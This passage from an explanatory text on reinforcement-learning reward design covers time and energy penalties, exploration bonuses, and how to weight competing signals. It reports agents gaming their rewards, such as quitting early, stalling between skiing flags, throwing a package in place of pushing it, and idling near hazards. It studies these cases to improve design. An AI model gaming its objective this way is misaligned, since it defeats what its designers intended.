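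When success earns 1 point, an attempt is worth making only if the probability of success, p, is greater than the total time penalty, cT. Here the robot needs a success rate above 25 percent. With practice it could have reached 95 percent, which would have given each attempt an expected reward of 0.70. But a robot that has learned to quit gets no more practice, so the penalty can keep it from ever becoming skilled enough for an attempt to be worthwhile.

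*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that if all rewards are negative, an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly will end its own existence immediately whenever it has an action that is certain to do so, because getting no reward is better than getting a negative one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 instead, ending its existence is the worst possible outcome. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes an agent's incentives when it can affect how long an episode lasts. The agent receives the constant at every step, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

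Rewarding an agent for being in a good position can cause the opposite problem, in which the agent stalls instead of completing the task. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a *Skiing* agent that received extra reward based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags, to encourage it to ski between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers added a reward proportional to its speed.

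When a skiing agent is rewarded for its speed, a slow run and a fast one earn the same undiscounted total on a course of fixed length, because speed added up over time is distance. The reward encourages a stationary agent to move, but it favors a quick finish only when combined with discounting or a time limit.

One way to stop an agent from quitting is to penalize it for ending an episode without success. If this failure penalty is F, the clumsy robot's attempt is worth −0.05 − 0.8F and quitting is worth −F, so trying is better once F exceeds 0.25. The failure penalty also makes a skilled robot more cautious, because the risky route becomes better only when the step penalty exceeds 0.0025 × (1 + F), which is 0.005 when F is 1.

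A time bonus also avoids the problem, because a failed attempt earns zero, the same as quitting, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Designers can also start with a very small step penalty and raise it once the agent succeeds reliably, or remove the actions that end the episode.

### Deadlines and timeouts

An agent can respond sensibly to a deadline only if it has information about the time left. When 50 steps remain, the delivery robot no longer has time for the safe route but can still finish the risky one. If it lacks that information, it has to choose the same route as it would at the start of the episode.

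*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares agents with and without the remaining time as an input. The standard agent, which lacks this input, always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too little time to get there. The agent with the input learns to stay where it is when it can't reach a goal in time, which is the best choice if moving is penalized.

Many time limits aren't part of the task, though. Designers often cut training episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. The algorithm then shouldn't assume that the agent could have earned nothing after the timeout. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* proposes adding the algorithm's estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. An agent trained this way learned to go for the most rewarding goal rather than the closest.

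*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* handles timeouts so that an agent can't escape step penalties by letting the time run out. At a timeout, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the episode continues with the same target and the step penalties keep adding up. Each reset also adds a penalty for the time it would take on a real robot. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

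The limit still affects learning. An untrained agent may need a long attempt to reach the target by chance, but if the limit is too long, the agent can spend most of its time stuck somewhere useless. The designer can tune the limit freely because it doesn't change the task under this rule.

### Progress and a shrinking bonus in Sonic

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes an OpenAI benchmark, based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games, that combines a progress reward with a time bonus. An agent gains points by moving right and loses them by moving left, and its progress reward totals 9,000 points at the end of every level, whatever the level's length. The completion bonus starts at 1,000 points and falls linearly to zero at 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes of play. The episode ends then, or earlier if the agent finishes the level or loses a life.

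On paper, this reward puts completion far ahead of speed. An agent that finishes in 3,000 timesteps earns 9,333 points, and one that finishes in half that time earns 9,667, less than 4 percent more. Suppose a careful agent is halfway through a level and on course to finish in 3,000 timesteps, with 4,833 points still to earn. A shortcut that saves 1,000 timesteps would add 222 points, so it is worth taking only if the extra risk of dying is below about 4.4 percent.

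Discounting changes this balance. Nichol and colleagues warn in a footnote that the discount factor may prevent agents from using a bonus at the end of an episode. One of their learning algorithms, PPO, used a discount factor of 0.99, so at the start of a level, a 667-point bonus that arrives 1,500 timesteps later is worth about 0.0002 points.

Discounting largely cancels the reward function's incentive for caution, because it gives the agent a much stronger reason to hurry and less to lose by dying. Moving at 6 points per timestep has a discounted value of about 600, against 300 for moving at 3 points per timestep, so doubling the speed doubles the return instead of adding 4 percent. The careful agent halfway through the level has only about 300 discounted points to lose.

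Discounting also makes detours look worse. In one level, the player has to go left for a while before continuing to the right, which takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. This is 300 to 450 timesteps, several times PPO's effective horizon. For training, Nichol and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent earned points only for getting further right than before in the episode, and lost none for going back. This removed the penalty for the detour, but did not indicate when to take one.

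Few of the agents got far enough for the time bonus to matter. PPO trained separately on each test level averaged 1,489 points over a million timesteps of play, while human players averaged 7,438. Agents with scores that low earned nearly all their points from the progress reward.

### Charging for energy and items

An efficiency signal works like a step penalty, except that the charge depends on what the agent uses. If an attempt takes T steps and uses E units of energy at a price of w per unit, it is worth

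p − cT − wE

Suppose the delivery robot uses 50 units of energy on the safe route and 90 on the risky one, where it has to drive fast over rough ground. With a step penalty of 0.004, the risky route was worth more, at 0.64 to 0.55. Adding a penalty of 0.003 per unit of energy makes the safe route worth more, at 0.40 to 0.37. The step penalty favors the risky route and the energy penalty favors the safe one, so changing either can change which route the robot takes. If the energy penalty is above 0.011, both routes are worth less than zero and the robot does best by quitting.

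A reward function can favor standing still even when the agent has no way to end the episode. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians with a penalty for energy use. Standing uses energy, but less per second than walking. Walking to a goal at distance d, at the most energy-efficient speed v*, uses less energy than standing until time runs out only if the time limit exceeds 2d/v*.

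The factor of two comes from how energy use rises with speed. If a person moving at speed v uses energy at a rate of a + bv², the energy per metre is a/v + bv, which is lowest when bv² equals a. At that speed, the person uses energy at a rate of 2a, twice the rate for standing. A pedestrian 10 seconds from the goal therefore saves energy by standing still if the episode lasts less than 20 seconds.

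Kwiatkowski and colleagues could have used longer episodes, but training would have taken more time. They proposed an extra penalty for pedestrians who haven't reached the goal by the end of an episode. They warned that, if calculated carelessly, this penalty can become enormous for a pedestrian who has hardly moved, or turn into a reward for one who has walked away from the goal.

If the agent has only a few of an item, the reward function should treat it differently from energy, because a robot that uses a repair kit now won't have it later. If the robot would need the kit later in the same episode and within the effective horizon, the agent can learn from the task reward when to save it, and an extra penalty would make it hoard kits. The return doesn't reflect needs that arise after the episode ends, so the designer has to set a penalty to account for them. A speed signal can also distort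 choices that have later consequences. In *Pokémon Red*, for instance, it could favour whichever starting Pokémon is nearest.

For a language-model agent, the resources are mostly tokens and tool calls. A designer with a fixed budget for any resource can also impose that budget as a constraint instead of penalizing the resource's use in the reward.

### Effort in simulated arm movements

Effort charges often serve another purpose, which is to make movements look natural. Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, tested how they interact with other signals in a study for CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They trained 60 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display showed one of four colours, and the arm had four seconds to press the matching button. At each step, the reward was

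r = w_bonus × f_bonus − w_distance × f_distance − w_effort × f_effort

where f_bonus is the reward for pressing the right button, f_distance increases with the finger's distance from that button, and f_effort measures effort, such as muscle activation or jerky motion.

The arm needed both the bonus and the distance term. Without the bonus, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side instead of pressing it. Without the distance term, no policy succeeded more than 25 percent of the time. With only a bonus and an effort penalty, the arm didn't move. An untrained arm hardly ever earns the bonus but is penalized for effort whenever it moves, so it faces much the same choice as the clumsy delivery robot.

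With a suitable distance term, the arm could press all four buttons without an effort term, but a well-scaled effort penalty helped prevent irregular movements, such as pressing a button with the back of the hand. If the penalty was too large, the arm did not move or reached only the buttons nearest its starting position.

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, with more than 500 policies and further tasks. They varied one weight at a time. Without an effort penalty, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to a 100 percent success rate in the button task, but larger weights slowed learning. Training converged in 12 million steps with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100. The effort weight had a narrower useful range. Weights from about 2 upwards tended to reduce success,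 depending on the effort measure, and weights above 10 made most versions fail. The most robust measure was the sum of squared muscle commands. Squaring penalizes one strong command more than two commands of half the strength, which favors spreading effort over time.

Removing the effort penalty didn't reliably make the arm faster, although speed and saving effort would seem to conflict. The distance term may explain this, because it already rewards speed. The arm loses points at every step until its finger reaches the button, and loses more the further away it is. Among policies that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, those trained with a squared distance term took considerably longer to press the buttons. Squaring shrinks the penalty for small distances, so the arm loses less by moving slowly over the last few centimetres.

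The completion bonus mattered less when the arm had to follow a moving target. The arm could earn the bonus at every step it stayed on the target, so the bonus worked much like the distance term, and weighting it heavily made the arm less accurate. Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a distance term and a completion bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movements are unstable. If the arm then stops approaching the target, they advise lowering the effort weight or raising the distance weight.

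## Rewarding exploration

Step and energy penalties lower an agent's reward while it searches, and a completion signal makes up for that loss only if the search succeeds. Undirected search rarely succeeds in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting keys and opening doors among deadly traps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million. Until the agent receives a reward, the algorithm has none to learn from.

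An exploration signal supplies one. The reward at step t becomes

r_t = e_t + βi_t

where e_t is the reward from the task, i_t is a bonus for meeting something new, and β is the bonus weight. Researchers call the first the extrinsic reward and the second the intrinsic reward. The designer has to decide how to measure newness and how large to make β.

### Counting and comparing

The simplest measure is N, the number of times the agent has visited a state, and the bonus can be 1/N or 1/√N. With 1/√N, the agent earns 1 point on its first visit, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. With 1/N, the hundredth visit earns 0.01. An agent that spends 10,000 steps in one state earns about 199 points with 1/√N and about 10 with 1/N, while one that visits 10,000 different states earns 10,000 either way. The square root makes the bonus fall at about the same rate as the error in the agent's estimates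 for that state, because the error in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Counting fails when the state is an image, because the exact same screen rarely comes up twice and almost every count is 1. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and measured how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If it goes from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is

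ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability from 10 to 12 percent, the pseudo-count is 4.4. If the estimate rises only to 10.1 percent, the pseudo-count is about 90, because another sighting barely changes the estimate for a familiar screen. An agent with this bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A program can also store past observations and compare each new one with them. The bonus is either the distance to the nearest stored observation or a fixed reward given when no stored observation is close enough. The designer's choice of distance measure determines which observations count as different.

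### Prediction error and random network distillation

Neural networks predict badly on inputs unlike those they trained on, so prediction error can also measure how new a situation is. Usually, a model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent receives the size of the error as a reward. Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of a large error. Only one, that the model has seen few similar examples, means that the situation is new. The others are that the outcome is random, that the model lacks information or capacity, and that training failed to find a good predictor.

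Random network distillation, or RND, is their way of removing the second and third causes.

1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trains it. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. A second network, the predictor, takes the same observation and produces its own list, f̂(x).
3. The agent's bonus is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
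4. The algorithm trains the predictor on the observations the agent has collected, which lowers the error for those observations and for similar ones.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but they give the predictor a fixed answer to learn for each observation. A good enough predictor might copy the target perfectly on all inputs, and new states would then earn no reward either. Burda and colleagues tested this possibility on handwritten digits, training the predictor mostly on zeros with a few examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell only as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

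The size of the error varies between games and during training, which makes β hard to choose. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns it generates. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) instead draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

Agents rewarded only with the RND bonus, not game points, consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also scored points, because collecting the keys that open new rooms earns points.

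### Novelty within an episode and over training

The designer must also decide when the memory of past observations should reset. If it resets at the start of each episode, the agent earns the bonus for leaving the first room again in every episode. If the memory lasts for all of training, leaving the first room soon earns the agent almost nothing, and it has to go further to earn more.

A lasting memory can leave the agent with no bonus for returning to an area it has only partly explored. Suppose it explores half of a level's west wing, then turns east and spends a long time there. By the time it finishes the east wing, the rooms leading to the unexplored half of the west wing earn no bonus, so the agent is no longer drawn through them. Researchers call this detachment. Never Give Up, an agent that DeepMind researchers published in 2020, uses both kinds of memory by multiplying a within-episode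 bonus by a factor that depends on novelty over all of training.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent's return should include bonuses it will earn after the current game ends. Burda and colleagues imagine a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her return stops at "game over", she has a strong reason not to try. If it continues into the next game and she dies, she loses only the time it takes to get back. They let the return from bonuses continue across games but end the return from game points when each game ends, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

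This requires separate estimates of the returns from game points and from the exploration bonus, which the algorithm then adds. Agents trained this way explored more rooms than agents with both returns cut off, though their average scores were similar. Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. Raising the discount factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the factor for the bonus as well made it worse.

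### The agent that watched the flowers

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, catching creatures and using them in battle. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, one of the game's main marks of progress. Whidden's first reward function therefore rewarded the agent for reaching new screens. Dharna and colleagues quote his account.

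At each step, the program looked for close matches to the current screen in an index of earlier ones, all stored as reduced images. If it found none within a set threshold, it rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the index. The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and people walking about produced a steady supply of new screens. These took much less effort to collect than the ones on the way to the next town.

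Suppose the water has 8 animation frames, the flowers have 2, and each of three people can stand on any of 10 tiles. A player who never moves can then see 8 × 2 × 10³, or 16,000, different screens.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. But a higher threshold can exclude small changes that matter, such as an item disappearing from the floor, so the right value depends on the game.

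Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap needed a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that observed raw pixels. If the agent's input had recorded only that flowers were present, their movement would have earned nothing. However, they warn that a higher-level description may create a similar problem. A list of the people and creatures in view would still change whenever someone took a step or a different wild Pokémon appeared, and the agent could earn rewards from those changes instead. Leaving them out of the input would prevent this, but the agent would then earn nothing for discovering a new creature.

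### The noisy TV

The flower-watching agent is an example of the "noisy TV" problem. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an agent that receives a bonus for prediction error comes across a television showing static. It never learns to predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus. The same happens with a coin. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, tossing the coin forever has a return of 25, while the bonus for anything the model can learn to predict eventually falls to zero.

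The trap can also appear in a game that has no television. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the model couldn't predict which room the agent would be in next. This agent averaged 400 points, while the agent trained with RND averaged 8,152.

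RND reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Its target output is fixed for every image of static, but each image is still new to the predictor. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the effect in MountainCar, the valley task with the weak car. They removed the standard rewards and added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent with RND visited 45.5 percent of the state space without the noisy action and 28.0 percent with it.

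Their alternative rewards learning progress, which is the model's expected error before its last update minus its expected error now. For the coin this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the agent has no reason to keep tossing. When noise was added to MountainCar, the method's coverage fell from 76.5 to 67.0 percent, the smallest drop of the seven methods and the best result with noise. Without noise, four of the other six methods covered more. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the pattern suggests that a designer should check whether the environment contains such noise before adding protection against it.

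Even a bonus that measures novelty as intended may lead the agent away from useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, or skip the inspection and keep the display. The display shows random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way, so inspecting is more informative. Yet every optimal policy skips the inspection with a count bonus over 64 or more steps, and with a bonus for improbable observations at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

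These proofs are about the best policies, so they don't depend on how well the learning algorithm works. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each some probability, rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, always favours the more informative policy. Computing that information exactly is rarely practical with images.

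### When the bonus competes with the task

A bonus that never fades changes the task, and according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it can bias the final policy away from the best one. Forbes and colleagues calculated when this happens in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal worth 1 point. Their agent also earned a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a position within an episode.

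Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and has visited its current square n times. Waiting one step delays the goal, which lowers the return by 1 − γ, but earns a bonus of α/(n + 1). With γ at 0.995 and α at 0.025, each delay lowers the return by 0.005. The bonus is 0.0125 for the first wait, 0.0083 for the second, 0.00625 for the third and 0.005 for the fourth. The best policy therefore waits three times before finishing, even if the agent has nowhere new to go. With a step penalty of 0.01, even the first wait would lower the return.

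At these settings, the agent hardly ever reached the goal without a bonus, and its episodes averaged 635 of a possible 640 steps. With the bonus, it learned the task but took 62 steps, while other agents in the same experiment needed fewer than 40.

RND agents loiter more dramatically. Burda and colleagues found that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because an agent seldom manages to get into them.

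In some tasks, adding an exploration bonus does not change the best policies, however large the bonus weight. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for an idealised task in which the agent reproduces a sequence piece by piece and its total bonus can only grow as it gets further. The result holds if the agent earns a reward for each piece. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, for the fraction it completed, the result holds when the discount factor γ exceeds (k − 1)/k for a sequence of k pieces, which is 0.95 for 20 pieces.

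### Fading and tuning the bonus

Reducing β during training discourages loitering, but as with a fading shaping reward, the designer has to guess how fast to reduce it. If β halves every million steps and the agent first reaches the second room after 5 million, new states from that room onward earn 1/32 of the bonus they would have earned at the start. If the bonus fades before the agent finds any task reward, the agent goes back to searching at random.

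Bonuses based on novelty or learning progress already fade in familiar places, and they can rise again in new ones. When Hou and colleagues trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus declined as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered an unseen region. A schedule that had reduced β to zero by then would have removed the bonus when it was useful.

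Designers can train a family of policies with different bonus weights instead of choosing one weight. Never Give Up includes a policy with a bonus weight of zero, which pursues only the task reward but learns from what the exploring policies find. Agent57 learns which bonus weight and discount factor to use in each game. It can therefore explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another, but this makes the system much more complicated.

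In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues proposed tuning the weight on the exploration bonus automatically. Their method treats task performance as a constraint, so the agent can pursue the bonus only to the extent that its task reward doesn't suffer. The weight rises when exploration helps and falls when it doesn't. Forbes and colleagues object that this requires extra networks, settings and optimisation steps, and doesn't guarantee that the best policy remains the best once the bonus is added.

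### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' own method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the agent its full bonuses during the episode, then subtracts them all on the last step, each enlarged to make up for discounting. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 point received 50 steps before the last leads to a deduction of 1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.65 points. The discounted bonuses and deductions add up to zero whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change, for the same reason as with potential-based shaping. The method works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, including count-based bonuses and RND.

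A bonus that always adds up to zero can still make the agent explore until the algorithm connects the loss at the end with the steps that caused it, which takes many episodes. However, a large loss on the last step discourages the agent from finishing. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus at every step, so that the final adjustment is about zero on average. They also tested versions that take back each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent earns it.

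These are their results in DoorKey with γ at 0.995 and α at 0.025:

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
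| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

All four versions that take the bonus back have the same guarantee about the best policy, but one of them never learned the task.

When a task is easy, any exploration bonus may distract the agent. Forbes and colleagues also trained agents to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 steps away. Without a bonus, the agent found the best route in about 500 episodes. With ordinary RND, it took around 4,000 to earn similar rewards. They then lengthened the cliff so that exploration would matter more, but the agent without a bonus still did about as well as the best agent with one.

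### Beyond *Montezuma's Revenge*

Much of the case for exploration bonuses rests on one game. Burda and colleagues compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without RND on six Atari games in which rewards are rare:

| Game | Without RND | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
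| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, combining several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but across the wider set of hard games they gave no meaningful advantage over occasional random actions. On games that need little exploration, the bonuses that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than occasional random actions.

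More recent bonuses also perform differently from game to game. Hou and colleagues' learning-progress bonus came first in four of six Atari games. A bonus based on the distance between states did best on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* but lost its entire score when idle actions produced random images.

Even on *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND has trouble with plans that span a whole level. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, although opening those doors would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and their agent only rarely found the solution by chance.

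## Setting the weights

The exploration bonus has a weight, β, and the penalties for time and energy have weights too. Most designers combine their signals in a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a signal and each w is its weight. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so the weights determine which signal gives way when two of them conflict.

### Scales and exchange rates

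The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the signal it multiplies. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per watt-hour, and a programmer switches the energy reading to joules. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the same weight now penalises energy 3,600 times as heavily. Designers can avoid this by dividing each signal by the largest total it can reach in an episode, so that each total runs from 0 to 1. The total matters more than the size of any single reward, because even a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 points over 1,000 steps.

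*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds a bonus for retrieving relevant material to the reward for language-model agents that search for information. The answer and the retrieval progress are each scored between 0 and 1, and the bonus is 0.25 times the retrieval score. A completely right answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can still reverse the ranking of partly right answers. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search receives a total of 0.85, while an answer that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress receives 0.80. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved rollouts and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts. A designer can run this check in minutes because it requires no new training.

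Once the scales are clear, the designer can read each pair of weights as a trade-off. The delivery robot earned 1 point per delivery and lost 0.004 points per step and 0.003 per unit of energy. One delivery is worth 250 steps or about 333 units of energy, and three steps are worth four units of energy. The designer should ask whether each trade is acceptable. If sending a replacement for a lost parcel takes 1,000 steps, the robot should not give up a delivery to save 250 steps. A step penalty of 0.001 would reflect the 1,000 steps a replacement takes, and if that were the only penalty, the robot would take the safe route.

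Overlapping signals distort these rates. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs. This counts damage to the car twice, although each penalty also covers something the other leaves out, such as injuries or ordinary wear. They suggest separating the shared part and counting it once.

They also suggest expressing every signal in money, so that the signals can be added without weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a route that adds this much risk has to save about 35 minutes to be worth taking. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

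### The crash risk in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues used exchange rates to test reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared leaving the car parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, and seven of those nine gave more points to the drive that crashed.

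One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earned 1 point per metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points if a collision damaged it completely. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate a return of 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. A crash lowered the return mainly because the car missed the progress it would have made afterwards.

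For the other two reward functions, they calculated how much crash risk would make driving and staying parked equally good. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the return. One of these reward functions was for crossing road junctions. It gave 1 point for crossing and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every time step. With the step penalties included, arriving was worth 0.8 points, crashing −10.1 and waiting until time ran out −1. This gives

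p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

so the reward function ranks driving above waiting even if the car crashes on 16 percent of its trips. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, which works out at one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths and ignore discounting, but the gap is far too large for those assumptions to explain.

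To make the junction reward require even the drunk teenagers' level of safety, roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000. A penalty that large could stop an unskilled agent from ever learning to drive, for the same reason that the clumsy delivery robot learned to quit. Knox and colleagues agree, but reply that this is a training problem and that the true reward should express the risk the designer accepts. They suggest starting from a better initial policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

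### Tuning weights by trial and error

Few designers derive their weights from exchange rates. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the trained agent behaved acceptably. Weights found this way may work only with the algorithm and training time the designer used. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining conflicting objectives as an open problem in driving.

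*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) automates reward design with a vision-language model, which processes video as well as text. The model divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask. The system trains a policy on every candidate. The model takes videos of the policies as input, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The system keeps the best candidate, and the model revises its terms and weights for the next round.

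Watching an agent's behaviour can reveal faults that its success rate doesn't show. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Rewards from Eureka, an earlier system that revised its reward code using only numerical results, led the humanoid to throw the package to the target. Lee and colleagues report that their system got the humanoid to push it properly. On some of their 16 tasks, their system had a lower success rate than Eureka. The evidence on how well the policies followed instructions depends on the judgement of a model based on GPT-4.1.

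### Trade-offs that no weights select

Even a perfect search for weights can miss the policy a designer wants. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two signals. Each is Pareto-optimal among the three, meaning that neither of the others does better on one signal without doing worse on the other. With weights w and 1 − w on the two signals, the policies' weighted totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced third policy never comes first. If it scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

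Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this is a general limit. When plotted, the Pareto-optimal policies form a curve called the Pareto front. No weighted sum favours the policies where the front bends inwards.

The limit disappears if the agent can choose between policies at random and only the averages matter. Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both signals, so the designer has no reason to want the balanced policy.

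But averages are sometimes the wrong measure. Suppose the two signals measure how much help a care robot gives each of two residents per day. With the coin toss, one resident gets no help on any given day. A designer who needs every run to be balanced could reward the lower of the two scores in each run. This reward is 0 for the first two policies and the coin toss, and 0.4 for the balanced policy. Averaging each signal across runs first and then taking the lower average would give the coin toss 0.5 and rank it first.

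A designer can also postpone the choice of weights. Some algorithms keep the signals separate and train a set of policies for different trade-offs, and the designer picks one later. Knox and colleagues suggest this would help when fuel prices vary, since the right weight on fuel changes from week to week. The designer still has to decide how to compare the policies, so the same checks on exchange rates between the signals apply.

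### Strict priority

A designer may want no gain in speed to justify any loss of safety. Strict priority does this by comparing policies on safety first and using speed only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second.

Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priorities. A large weight only approximates one. Suppose completing the task earns 100 points and the speed signal runs from 0 to 1. Any run that completes the task then outscores any run that doesn't. On average, though, a policy that succeeds half a percentage point less often loses only 0.5 points, so it still scores higher overall if its average speed score is 0.6 higher. A larger weight on completion would fix this case, but the same problem could recur when the difference in success rates is smaller.

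Designers rarely want exact strict priority either. It would make the delivery robot accept any delay to raise its success rate from 95 to 95.001 percent. If safety had strict priority for a self-driving car, and every drive carried some risk, the best policy would be to stay parked. Most designers who say safety comes first want the car to reach an acceptable level of safety and then drive well, which is easier to express as a constraint.

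### Gates and products

A gate adds one signal to the reward only if another is satisfied. The delivery robot's time bonus was gated, since a failed delivery received no bonus. Gates are also common in training language-model agents that use tools, where the condition is usually correctness.

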